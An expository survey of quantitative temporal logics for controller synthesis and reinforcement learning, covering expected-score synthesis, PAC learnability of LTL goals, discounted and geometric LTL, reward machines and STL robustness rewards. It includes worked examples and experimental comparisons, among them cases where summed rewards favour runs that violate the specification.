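Synthesis can prepare for surprises in advance by working out a response to every input. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* also grades finite runs with the functions of LTL[F]. One of its examples is a home robot that should cook dinner, wash the dishes and do the laundry before its battery runs out. Dinner matters most, followed by the dishes. We could write this as

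F dinner ⊕4/7 (F dishes ⊕2/3 F laundry),

which gives dinner a weight of 4/7, the dishes 2/7 and the laundry 1/7. Dinner alone scores more than the other two together. Each chore is either done or not, so these weights reproduce strict priority exactly.

If the specification has the form "if the assumption holds, do the task", the robot may stop in the middle of the kitchen once the assumption fails, even if it could still do something useful. A designer can add a second implication for this case, such as "if the power fails, return to the dock". The home robot's fallback could be to do the same chores in the same order with whatever charge is left.

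The controller can follow a fallback only if it can tell that the assumption has failed. An assumption such as "the power stays on" fails at a definite step, after which the controller can change its plan. But the controller can never observe a failure of the earlier assumption that the cat eventually leaves each room, because however long the cat has stayed, it may still leave. A robot vacuum cleaner that relies on this assumption may wait forever. If the assumption is instead that the cat leaves within ten minutes, the robot can give up after ten minutes and clean the other room.

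## Maximising the expected score when outcomes are random

With a ten-minute limit, the robot vacuum cleaner stops waiting for the cat after ten minutes, whether the cat usually leaves after eleven minutes or never moves. If the designer knows how likely each input is, a controller can maximise the expected score instead of the guaranteed score.

Almagor and Kupferman give the example of a hard drive that should close a connection as early as possible. If it closes at the first step, it loses any data that arrives at the second, and the run scores 0. Closing at the second step is always safe but scores only 1/2 if no data arrives. Let p be the probability that data arrives:

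| Controller | Data arrives | No data | Worst run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes at the first step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Closes at the second step | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 |

Closing early has the higher expected score whenever p is below 1/3. With p = 0.1, closing early averages 0.9 and closing late averages 0.55. A designer who looks only at the worst run would close late even if data arrived in only one run in a million.

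Almagor and Kupferman also use the highest score that a controller can reach with probability 1, which lies between the worst-run value and the expected value. This score differs from the worst-run value only if the bad runs together have probability 0, like the runs in which random requests stop forever.

### From a formula to an MDP

The input to the synthesis problem is an LTL[F] formula and a probability distribution over the environment's inputs. In the basic version, each input proposition holds with probability 1/2 at every step. Almagor and Kupferman turn the formula into an MDP as follows:

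1. For each possible value of the formula, they build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs with that value. These automata must be deterministic. The earlier automaton for LTL[F] guesses whether a grant comes at the next step, but a controller can't guess an input that is still to be drawn.
2. They run all the automata side by side. The controller picks the outputs and chance picks the inputs, so the combination is an MDP.
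3. With probability 1, a run ends up in some set of states and never leaves it. Every state in such a set gets a reward, which is the highest value that the controller can secure with probability 1 from there. All other states get 0.
4. They look for the strategy with the highest long-run average reward. The finitely many steps before the run settles don't affect this average, so it equals the value that the run can secure where it settles.

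A formula of size n has up to 2^n values, so there may be that many automata, each with doubly exponentially many states. Their product has at most (2^(2^(cn)))^(2^n) = 2^(2^((c+1)n)) states for some constant c, which is still doubly exponential. Finding the best strategy takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The problem is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete, like Boolean synthesis. Some finite-state controller always attains the best expected value.

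The designer can replace the coin flips with another MDP that generates the inputs. For example, clients might be more likely to make a request if the scheduler has just refused one.

### Keeping a guarantee

A good average can hide terrible runs. Almagor and Kupferman describe a server that sends four messages over a channel that may be noisy. An encoded message always gets through and scores 3/4 because encoding has a cost. A plain message scores 1 if the channel is clear and 0 if it is noisy. A run's score is the average over the four messages. Here is how three servers do if each message meets noise with probability 0.1:

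| Server | Worst run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes nothing | 0 | 0.9 |
| Encodes two messages | 0.375 | 0.825 |
| Encodes everything | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A designer can ask for the best expected score among controllers that reach some threshold with probability 1. To solve this, Almagor and Kupferman first remove every action that could lead to a state from which the threshold cannot be reached, then proceed as before. The complexity stays the same. The hard constraint can also be a different formula from the one being maximised.

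A threshold of 1/3 rules out the first server. The second meets it, but a server that learns after each message whether the channel was noisy can do better. It can send plain messages until one more loss would make 1/3 impossible, and encode only from then on. It still guarantees 0.375, and its expected score is about 0.899. The guarantee barely lowers the expected score here because the server rarely has to start encoding.

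The designer may also know something about the inputs, for example that the channel changes only after every second message. The server can then send the first message of each pair unencoded and encode the second only if there was noise during the first. If each pair is noisy with probability 0.1, this raises the expected score to about 0.94, and the guaranteed score is again 0.375.

In general, Almagor and Kupferman maximise the expected score over the runs that satisfy the assumption. Their method resets the MDP to its initial state once the assumption is certain to fail, so runs that violate the assumption contribute nothing to the expected score.

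Scoring the implication "if the assumption holds, then …" would select the same controller as averaging only over runs where the assumption holds, provided the controller can't influence the inputs. But it would inflate the score. If the assumption holds in one run out of ten, even a useless controller scores 0.9. If the controller can influence the inputs, averaging only over runs where the assumption holds doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because a controller could still remove a run that is going badly from the average by making the assumption fail.

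### A small error in a probability

All of this requires knowing the probabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent starts without them and must find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and observing the results. Its estimates always contain some error, and for some formulas even a tiny error matters.

If a system is safe at step 0 and then fails permanently with probability ε at each step, it survives n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows whenever ε > 0. The probability of "always safe" is therefore 1 if ε = 0 and 0 for any positive ε, however small.

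Now discount "always" with η(i) = λ^i. A run that first fails at step n scores 1 − λ^n, and the probability of this is ε(1 − ε)^(n−1). Summing over n gives the expected score

1 − ελ/(1 − λ(1 − ε)).

With λ = 0.99, the two compare like this:

| ε | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "always safe" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score of discounted "always safe" | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

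The discounted score changes gradually with ε, so a good estimate of ε gives a good estimate of the score. But a system that is certain to fail eventually, after 10,000 steps on average, still scores 0.99, so that score does not mean "99% safe". Raising λ to 0.999 lowers the score to about 0.91 and makes it more sensitive to errors in ε. As λ approaches 1, the jump at ε = 0 returns.

### Which LTL goals come with a learning guarantee

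The usual standard for a learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance and a small probability δ. Whatever the environment's transition probabilities, the algorithm must produce a policy within the tolerance of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend only on the tolerance, δ, and the numbers of states and actions.

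*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. For example, "safe for 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

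The proof uses two environments that look the same until the agent leaves the waiting state in which it starts. The agent has two actions there. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability p, and action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second, the actions are swapped. If the agent reaches neither the goal nor the trap, it stays in the waiting state and can try again. An agent that always chooses the right action reaches the goal with probability 1.

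An agent that has only ever seen "nothing happens" can't tell which environment it is in. Whatever policy it settles on, the probabilities of reaching the goal in the two environments add up to 1, so the policy can't be close to optimal in both. In at least one of them, the agent therefore ends up with a bad policy at least half the time. The probability of seeing nothing in N tries is at least (1 − p)^N, so a PAC guarantee requires (1 − p)^N/2 ≤ δ, or

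N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 tries if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of tries fixed in advance is enough.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, they find a loop that gives one verdict if the run repeats it forever, but that the run can leave after any number of repetitions to get the other verdict. For "always safe", the loop consists of safe steps, and a single failure at any time violates the formula. They then label the two environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching the goal.

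The result holds even for an agent with a simulator that can test any action in any state, but it depends on demanding a guarantee for all environments. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then 299 tries without a failure give 95% confidence that an action never fails. Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the problem, such as using a finitary formula or accepting an algorithm that reports how good its policy is, even if it may report that the policy is "possibly worthless".

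Algorithms without a PAC guarantee can still converge. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) converts an LTL formula into discounted rewards whose best policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. According to Yang and colleagues, however, this requires a parameter setting that depends on the unknown probabilities. In their tests on the two environments, the number of samples the algorithm needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

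### Operators that expire at random

Littman, Topcu and colleagues had already pointed out this problem for "always" in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), and proposed a logic to avoid it. They wanted a language in which the same task description works in every environment, which is often not true of ordinary rewards.

Suppose an agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. One route passes through a bad state for a single step. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The designer wants the second route for every p below 1, because the first never succeeds. Suppose reaching the goal adds 1 to the score, each step in a bad state subtracts r, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step. The total penalty for being stuck is then 5 times the penalty for a single bad step. If p =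 0.1, the second route's expected penalty is half that of a single bad step, and the agent chooses this route for any r above 0.16. If p = 0.3, the expected penalty is one and a half times that of a single bad step, and no penalty r makes the agent choose the second route.

The formula ¬bad U goal gives the first route a score of 0 in both cases, because one bad step makes it false.

*Geometric LTL* keeps such formulas but gives each temporal operator a random lifetime. At each step, the operator continues with probability λ and otherwise expires. "Always safe" holds if the system stays safe until the operator expires, and "eventually" fails if the operator expires before its condition is met.

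For these simple formulas, the result is the same as with discounting. An operator is still active at step n with probability λ^n, so a system that first fails at step n satisfies the formula with probability 1 − λ^n. The 0.91 in the earlier table is therefore also the probability that the system satisfies the geometric formula, meaning that it completes a mission of random length, about 100 steps on average, without failing.

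The two approaches combine formulas differently. If a run scores 0.9 on one requirement and 0.8 on another, discounted LTL scores their conjunction 0.8, the minimum of the two. In geometric LTL the lifetimes are independent, so the probability that both requirements succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as in the product reading of LTL.

### Discounted LTL for a learning agent

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues use discounted LTL rather than geometric LTL, where they find the meaning of nested operators unclear. Their agent maximises the expected satisfaction value.

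Unlike LTLdisc[D], their version also discounts X ("next") and requires every temporal operator to have an exponential discount with a factor below 1. It therefore has no undiscounted "always" (G). Suppose a scheduler grants every request immediately for 500 steps and then ignores all later requests. Under G(request → Fη grant), it scores 0. If the outer G is also discounted, with a factor of 0.99, it scores above 0.99.

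By accepting this tolerance, Alur and colleagues get a PAC guarantee. Because every operator is discounted, the agent can ignore everything after a fixed number of steps, which is 459 for a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. The method in the proof is impractical because it treats every possible history as a separate state, and even one proposition gives 2^459 histories of that length. Their definition of PAC learning also allows the number of samples to grow at any rate, whereas Yang and colleagues require it to be polynomial.

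**Equal discount factors.** If all operators share the same factor λ, the formula reduces to ordinary discounted reward. Alur and colleagues construct a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that issues a reward at each step depending on its state. The discounted total of these rewards equals the formula's value on every run. A reward of 1 − λ at every step adds up to exactly 1, and the rest follows from that:

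- For "always safe", the machine pays 1 − λ at each step until the first failure and nothing afterwards. A failure at step n gives 1 − λ^n.
- For "eventually grant", it pays nothing until the first grant and 1 − λ at each step from then on. A grant at step n gives λ^n.
- For "not φ", it replaces each reward c with 1 − λ − c.
- For "φ₁ or φ₂", it tracks how far one formula's total is ahead of the other's, and divides this lead by λ at each step. Once the lead reaches 1, the other formula can't catch up, because all future rewards together are worth at most 1 on this scale. The machine then follows only the leader.

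Any standard algorithm for discounted rewards can then learn the task, and some finite-memory policy is optimal, though it may need a large memory. Alur and colleagues use the example of "always p, and eventually not p", which is a contradiction in LTL. In the discounted version, an agent that keeps p true for k steps scores the smaller of 1 − λ^k and λ^k. With λ = 0.99, the best choice is 69 steps, which scores about 0.5, so the agent has to count to 69. With λ = 0.999, it has to count to 693.

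**Different discount factors.** An optimal policy may now need unlimited memory. To adapt the paper's example, suppose a machine takes a random time to warm up, and the agent can then run it for as long as it likes before switching it off for good. The formula is

Fλ₁ Gλ₂ running ∧ Fλ₂ off,

which asks for a long period of operation that starts soon, and for the machine to be off soon as well. If the warm-up takes i steps and the machine runs for k steps, the score is the smaller of λ₁^i · (1 − λ₂^k) and λ₂^(i+k). With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best running times are:

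| Warm-up (steps) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best running time (steps) | 69 | 127 | 475 |

The agent must remember how long the warm-up took, which has no upper limit. But a run with a 50-step warm-up scores about 0.005 at best, so an agent that eventually stops counting loses very little. Finite memory is always enough to come within any chosen tolerance of the best value. Alur and colleagues leave open how to compute an exactly optimal policy for formulas with different factors, even when the probabilities are known.

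### Learning the original goal in the limit

Discounting makes a goal learnable by changing it. A designer who wants to keep the original goal, such as "eventually reach the goal" however long it takes, can instead give up knowing when learning is finished, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026).

PAC learning becomes possible if the agent knows a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. Their algorithm guesses one and keeps lowering it. In stage k, it assumes that no transition is rarer than 1/2^k, and it aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. Three facts then lead to the result:

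- At some stage the guess falls below the true minimum. From then on, the PAC guarantee holds.
- The algorithm considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal.
- The failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

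With probability 1, from some stage onwards every policy is optimal. Earlier work had shown only that the policies' values approach the best value. Palasamudram and colleagues also argue that the result extends to all of LTL, since one can reduce any LTL goal to reaching a set of states.

This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because the stage at which the guarantee begins depends on the unknown probabilities. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the guarantee begins no earlier than stage 20, but the agent cannot work this out without knowing that probability. A small gap between policies can delay the guarantee much further. For an environment with ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the paper's lower bound on the gap is about 10^−58, and the tolerance does not become that small until stage 193.

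The algorithm performed much better in practice. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of these benchmarks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best value began to converge only around stage 16. A user would therefore have had the best policy long before being able to confirm it from the bounds.

### Several agents with their own goals

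An environment may also contain agents with goals of their own, rather than being hostile or random. Other drones in the same airspace, for example, may change their behaviour in response to the controller's. SL[F], the extension of LTL[F] to several agents mentioned earlier, can describe such situations. Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours*, build it on *strategy logic*, whose formulas can state that an agent has a strategy with a certain effect. In SL[F], the value of "there is a strategy such that φ" is the highest value of φ over all strategies. Atomic propositions can also take values between 0 and 1, which can represent a drone's height.

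A group of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In ordinary strategy logic this is either true or false, but a formula in SL[F] can measure how stable the group is by how much an agent could gain by deviating.

Suppose two clients share a server. If they take turns, each scores 0.9. If only one grabs the server whenever it can, it scores 1 and the other scores 0.4. If both grab, each scores 0.5. Taking turns isn't an equilibrium, but neither client can gain more than 0.1 by deviating, so it is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* for any ε of at least 0.1. Both clients grabbing is a true equilibrium, but it leaves both much worse off. A designer who maximised stability alone would choose it. Since F can contain averages, a formula can weigh stability against the clients' scores.

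Bouyer and colleagues prove that model checking for SL[F] is decidable by translating strategies into quantified atomic propositions. For formulas with up to k such quantifiers, model checking is (k + 1)-EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can be a tower of k + 1 exponentials. The result for SL[F] is similar, with k measuring how deeply the strategy quantifiers are nested, so no tower of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas.

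Moves in SL[F] have no random outcomes. Bouyer and colleagues mention Baier and others' variant of strategy logic for random systems, in which model checking is undecidable unless each agent's strategy depends only on the current state.

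## Turning formulas into rewards for learning agents

Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. They assume that the agent receives a reward after every step and that each reward depends only on the current state and action. But whether a run satisfies a temporal formula can depend on the whole sequence of states. Suppose a robot has to visit A and then B, written F(A ∧ F B). If a run earns 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, a robot that starts by moving at random may need thousands of attempts before it earns its first 1. A run that reaches A and narrowly misses B earns the same 0 as a run in which the robot never moves.

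The reward for arriving at B also depends on whether the robot has already been to A. A state that contains only the robot's position doesn't record this. Halfway between the two places, the robot should go to A if it hasn't been there yet and to B if it has, but a policy based only on position has to act the same way in both cases.

### Memory from an automaton

An automaton for the formula can supply the missing memory:

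| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| looking for A | the robot reaches A | looking for B | 0 |
| looking for B | the robot reaches B | finished | 1 |

The agent now chooses each action based on the pair formed by its position and the automaton's state. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so any standard algorithm applies. With 100 positions and three automaton states, there are 300 pairs. An agent that instead remembered its last ten positions would have to learn about up to 100^10 combinations.

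This automaton is a simple reward machine. It solves the memory problem, but the agent still gets no reward until it finishes the task, unless the designer also rewards it for reaching A.

### Robustness as the reward

Robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a signal temporal logic formula, gives failed runs different scores. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that maximising robustness worked better for a learning agent than maximising the probability of satisfying the formula in two simulated navigation tasks.

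In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) adapted both goals to Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Neither goal is a sum of rewards for single steps, so Q-learning doesn't apply directly. They added recent states to the current one as memory and used the log-sum-exp approximation. For "eventually", this takes the logarithm of the sum of e^(βa) over all steps, where a is the margin at each step. The logarithm doesn't change which run scores highest, so an algorithm can drop it and use e^(βa) as the reward for each step. They proved bounds on the performance of the resulting policies and tested the method in simulation.

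When outcomes are random, dropping the logarithm can change which policy is best. With β = 10 and only the best step of each run counted, a policy whose best margin is always 0.5 earns e^5, or about 148. A policy whose best margin is 1 in one run out of a hundred and −1 in the rest averages about e^10/100, or 220, although it violates the formula in 99% of runs.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used the robustness of the whole run as the reward. In simulation, their agents learned faster and reached better policies than agents with hand-written rewards. Li and colleagues also taught a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster, for which it had to learn where to move its hand and when to open the gripper. They rescaled the gripper's margins to match the others, so that the choice of units wouldn't favour one part of the task. A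 follow-up, *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), smoothed the robustness so that the learning algorithm could use its gradients.

### A monitor that pays at every step

An agent scored on its whole run gets no reward until the end. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, instead reward the agent at every step, according to the formula's value on the run so far.

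The name LTLf[F] suggests a finite-run version of LTL[F], but the logic's grammar has no weighted averages or other added functions. It is the min/max reading of LTL on finite runs, with atomic propositions that take values between 0 and 1, as in the logic of Faella and colleagues. The designer instead assigns a weight to each of several formulas, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum of their values.

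In one of their examples, a cart has to balance a pole and move to a target position. The formula G *balanced* has weight 4 and F G *reach_goal* has weight 2. If the worst tilt so far gave *balanced* the value 0.7 and the cart is now halfway to the target, the reward is 4 · 0.7 + 2 · 0.5 = 3.8.

The monitor calculates these values with registers, which store one number each:

- For G p, a register holds the smallest value of p so far.
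- For F p, it holds the largest value so far.
- For p U q, the monitor combines a running minimum of p with a running maximum of q.
- For F G p and G F p, it reports the current value of p, because on a finite run both formulas equal p at the last step.

The monitor computes "not" as 1 − x, "and" as min and "or" as max, using the registers of the formula's parts. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the formula. If a run violates a safety formula such as "never enter the water", the monitor replaces all later rewards with a fixed value of 0 or less.

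As defined in the paper, however, the monitor doesn't give the agent enough memory. The agent sees the states of the environment and the monitor, but not the registers. The monitor goes through the same sequence of states whatever the agent does. Take F A ∧ F B, which requires the robot to visit A and B in any order. Only the registers record whether it has been to A, so halfway between A and B it still can't tell where to go. The paper's proof that this pair of states is enough doesn't account for the reward also depending on the registers. Letting the agent see them would fix this, but it would then have to learn from more inputs.

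Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitor in 12 standard environments. They compared it with hand-written rewards, mostly the ones that come with the environments, and with a Boolean monitor. To judge the agents, they used a separate measure of task completion at the end of each episode, which the agents never saw. The table gives the average over training, in percent:

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
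|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cart-pole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car (drive a weak car up a hill) | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
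| Island Navigation (stay out of the water) | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt (save a vase) | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban (don't push a box into a corner) | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, but by less than three points in six of the 12. The hand-written reward was still the best in nine environments. The largest gain, 90 points in Acrobot, doesn't come from graded values alone, because the quantitative specification also rewarded speed and gave the goal five times as much weight.

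### When the highest total breaks the rule

Paying the agent at every step creates a new problem, because the agent maximises the sum of the payments and the formula's value is not a sum. Suppose a robot must reach a goal within ten steps, and its margin is negative until it gets there. Here are two runs:

| | Nine steps at −1, then one at +1 | Ten steps at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | true | false |
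| Robustness | 1 | −0.1 |
| Sum of the margins | −8 | −1 |
| Sum of the robustness of the run so far | −8 | −1 |

An agent that maximises either sum prefers the second run, in which it waits just outside the goal. "Eventually" requires only one good step, but every bad step lowers the sum. Exponential rewards prevent this only if β is large enough. With β = 1, the two runs have total rewards of about 6 and 9, so the agent still prefers the run that violates the formula. With β = 10, the totals are about 22,000 and 4, so it prefers the first run.

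The same can happen with values between 0 and 1. An agent that waits at closeness 0.45 for ten steps collects a total reward of 4.5 from a monitor for F goal, while one that stays at 0 and reaches the goal at step ten collects 1. If the episode continues, the successful agent receives 1 at every later step, and its total exceeds the waiting agent's from step 17. If the episode ends at the goal, the successful agent's total stays at 1, below the waiting agent's.

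In Mountain Car, the engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to swing back and forth to gain speed, and the episode ends when it reaches the flag. At each step, the monitor gives a reward of up to 50 for the closest approach so far and up to 25 for the highest speed. A car that almost reaches the flag and rolls back therefore keeps receiving nearly the maximum reward, while a car that reaches it receives nothing more.

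The results don't show whether any agent learned to avoid the flag. The 42.3% corresponds to an average final position of about −0.48, and in the standard version of this environment the car starts between −0.6 and −0.4, so most episodes can't have ended at the flag. But the Acrobot specification has the same flaw, and agents nearly reached full completion there.

Adalat and Belardinelli report one case in which graded rewards misled agents. In Cliff Walking, rewards based on distance to the goal were high around the dangerous squares, which drew the agents into an unproductive area. The researchers went back to true-or-false propositions for that environment.

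A wrong sign can have a similar effect. The published specification for Frozen Lake gives "never reach a hole" a weight of −10. Taken literally, this subtracts 10 from the agent's reward at every step it stays out of the holes. This may be a misprint, since the text describes the weight as a penalty for falling in.

### Agents that settle for the first reward

An agent can get stuck even when the reward favours the right behaviour. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), the designer draws the reward machine and uses STL formulas to trigger its transitions. For example, a transition might occur when the robustness of "too close to another car for ten steps" passes a chosen threshold.

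The first test used a grid where the agent must pick up a key and then open a door. The reward machine has one transition for the key and one for the door, each with its own reward. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm but got a reward only for opening the door. On a 7 × 7 grid, both agents scored 0.97 on average. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent with the reward machine scored 0.98 and took 27 steps on average, while the other scored 0.20 and took 926. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and 0.20 is about what one success and four failures would give. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the extra memory from that of the extra reward.

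In the second test, a cart had to balance a pole, visit region A on the left, and then move to region B on the right and stay there. The reward machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had visited A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents reached A and stayed there, receiving about 800 per episode, while agents that completed the task received about 3,000. The stuck agents would have received more reward by completing the task, unlike the robot that waited outside its goal, but they never explored far enough to find the higher reward.

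Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour with another formula:

F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0).

The formula is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. A second reward machine ended the episode as soon as this happened. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000. An episode can't end this way before step 400 of 500, so a stuck agent loses at most about 200. The agent can also avoid triggering the formula by briefly moving the cart to the right and then returning to A.

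Experiments on a simulated highway used one set of formulas to reward the agents and another to test them. Short formulas, covering at most ten steps, triggered rewards and penalties for speed, lane choice and distance to other cars. Longer formulas, such as "at some point, stay in the right lane for 15 steps", served only to test the agents during training. Lowering the reward for staying out of the right lane increased the share of test episodes that satisfied the 15-step formula. Separate tests let the designer notice when an agent collects more reward without driving better.

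### Rewarding progress, success or compliance

One way to keep the sum in line with the formula is to pay for changes in robustness. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for tasks that combine STL-like requirements in a tree. Let Φ be the robustness of the run so far. The reward for a step is

γ · (Φ after the step) − (Φ before the step),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 1, everything between the first and last values cancels, and the total is the final robustness minus the initial one. Suppose both robots in the ten-step example start with a margin of −1. The first gets nothing for nine steps and then 2. The second gets 0.9 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The run that satisfies the formula now earns more, and the second robot still gets some credit for moving closer.

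Once a run has broken an "always" rule, its robustness can't become positive again, so the agent may get no further guidance. *Temporal Behavior Trees* adds a term to the reward for this case. The paper shows that maximising the expected total reward is then equivalent to maximising the expected final robustness minus a safety penalty.

Discounting can cause problems if episodes differ in length. The total is γ^T times the final robustness, minus the initial robustness, where T is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, a final robustness of −0.5 contributes about −0.45 after ten steps but only −0.18 after a hundred, so an agent that is going to fail gains by failing later.

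Expected robustness may also be the wrong objective. Suppose policy X always scores 0.5, and policy Y scores 10 in one run out of five and −1 in the others. Y has the higher expected robustness, 1.2, but violates the formula in 80% of runs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, reject expected robustness for this reason and instead maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Every run that scores above the threshold of 0 then counts equally as a success, so X gets 1 and Y gets 0.2.

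If the agent also has another aim, such as saving energy, the formula can be a constraint. Suppose a robot uses 5 extra units of energy to keep a rule. If it gets a bonus λ for keeping the rule, it ignores the rule when λ is below 5 and keeps it when λ is above 5. The designer usually doesn't know this threshold, but the learning algorithm can find it by raising λ when too few runs keep the rule and lowering λ when more than enough do. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Ikemoto and Ushio that uses multipliers like λ for STL constraints. If the designer asks for 95% compliance, λ may keep moving around 5 while the robot switches between obeying the rule and ignoring it. The algorithm still needs enough memory to know whether a run has kept the rule.

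### Keeping track of deadlines

Memory is harder to provide for STL than for LTL because STL deadlines refer to clock time. For example, under the rule "from some point on, whenever the robot leaves the target region, it must return within one time unit", each departure starts its own timer, and several timers may run at once. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore translate the formula into an automaton that can follow several branches in parallel, each with a clock. Their reward machine records the clock readings and how the run's total weight of 1 is divided among the automaton states. The agent sees this record as part of its state and has an extra action to declare that the "some point" has come.

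The machine treats each position as slightly uncertain. In their example, the target region runs from 3 to 5, and a position of 3.1 counts as 60% inside and 40% outside. The outside part splits equally between two obligations, which are to return in time and to keep following the rule afterwards. Only the first has to wait for a timer, so 0.2 of the weight waits and 0.8 remains accepted. The reward is 0.1 times the accepted weight. After the agent has declared the starting point, the example continues like this:

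| Position | Accepted | Waiting | Rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the third reading, the first timer has reached 1.2, so the weight still pending on it is permanently rejected. The robot has kept the rule, though, because all three positions are inside the region. The rejected weight penalizes the robot for staying near the edge. This encourages a safety margin without letting a very large margin in one run offset a violation in another.

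Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected total reward is 1, the maximum. But a total of 1 requires the full reward at every step from the start. A robot that needs time to reach a target gets no reward on the way, so even a perfect policy scores below 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The experiments used a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. In each case, one coordinate had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. In a harder version, it also had to return to the range −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The comparison agents remembered the last 5, 50 or 500 observations, or used a neural network with its own memory. Their reward at each step was the robustness calculated so far.

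On the easier task, agents with the reward machine quickly learned to satisfy the formula in every test run. They did better than the comparison agents everywhere except on one of the robot arms, where the comparison agents were competitive. On the harder task, the comparison agents did much worse, while agents with the reward machine still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. A version that counted each position only as inside or outside had similar success rates but usually smaller margins.

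These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from better memory, because the comparison agents also had a different reward. Summing robustness over the steps can give the wrong run a higher total, as in the ten-step example. An agent that remembered 500 observations had access to the whole episode, since no episode was longer than that, though learning from so many inputs may have been hard.

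The list of timers can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues capped it at 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine treats any new obligation as failed. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) proposes a different reward for all of STL. It is based on spatiotemporal tubes, which are time-varying regions the system should stay inside.

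### Learning more from failed runs

A designer can also keep the original true-or-false reward and help the agent learn from it. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, do this with formulas that contain inequalities directly. In one of their tasks, a simulated car must pass a checkpoint before going to its goal. The condition for the checkpoint is

(x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03².

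A general-purpose solver evaluates these conditions, so the designer doesn't have to write separate code to check whether each proposition is true. An automaton provides the memory, and the agent gets a reward only when it completes the task.

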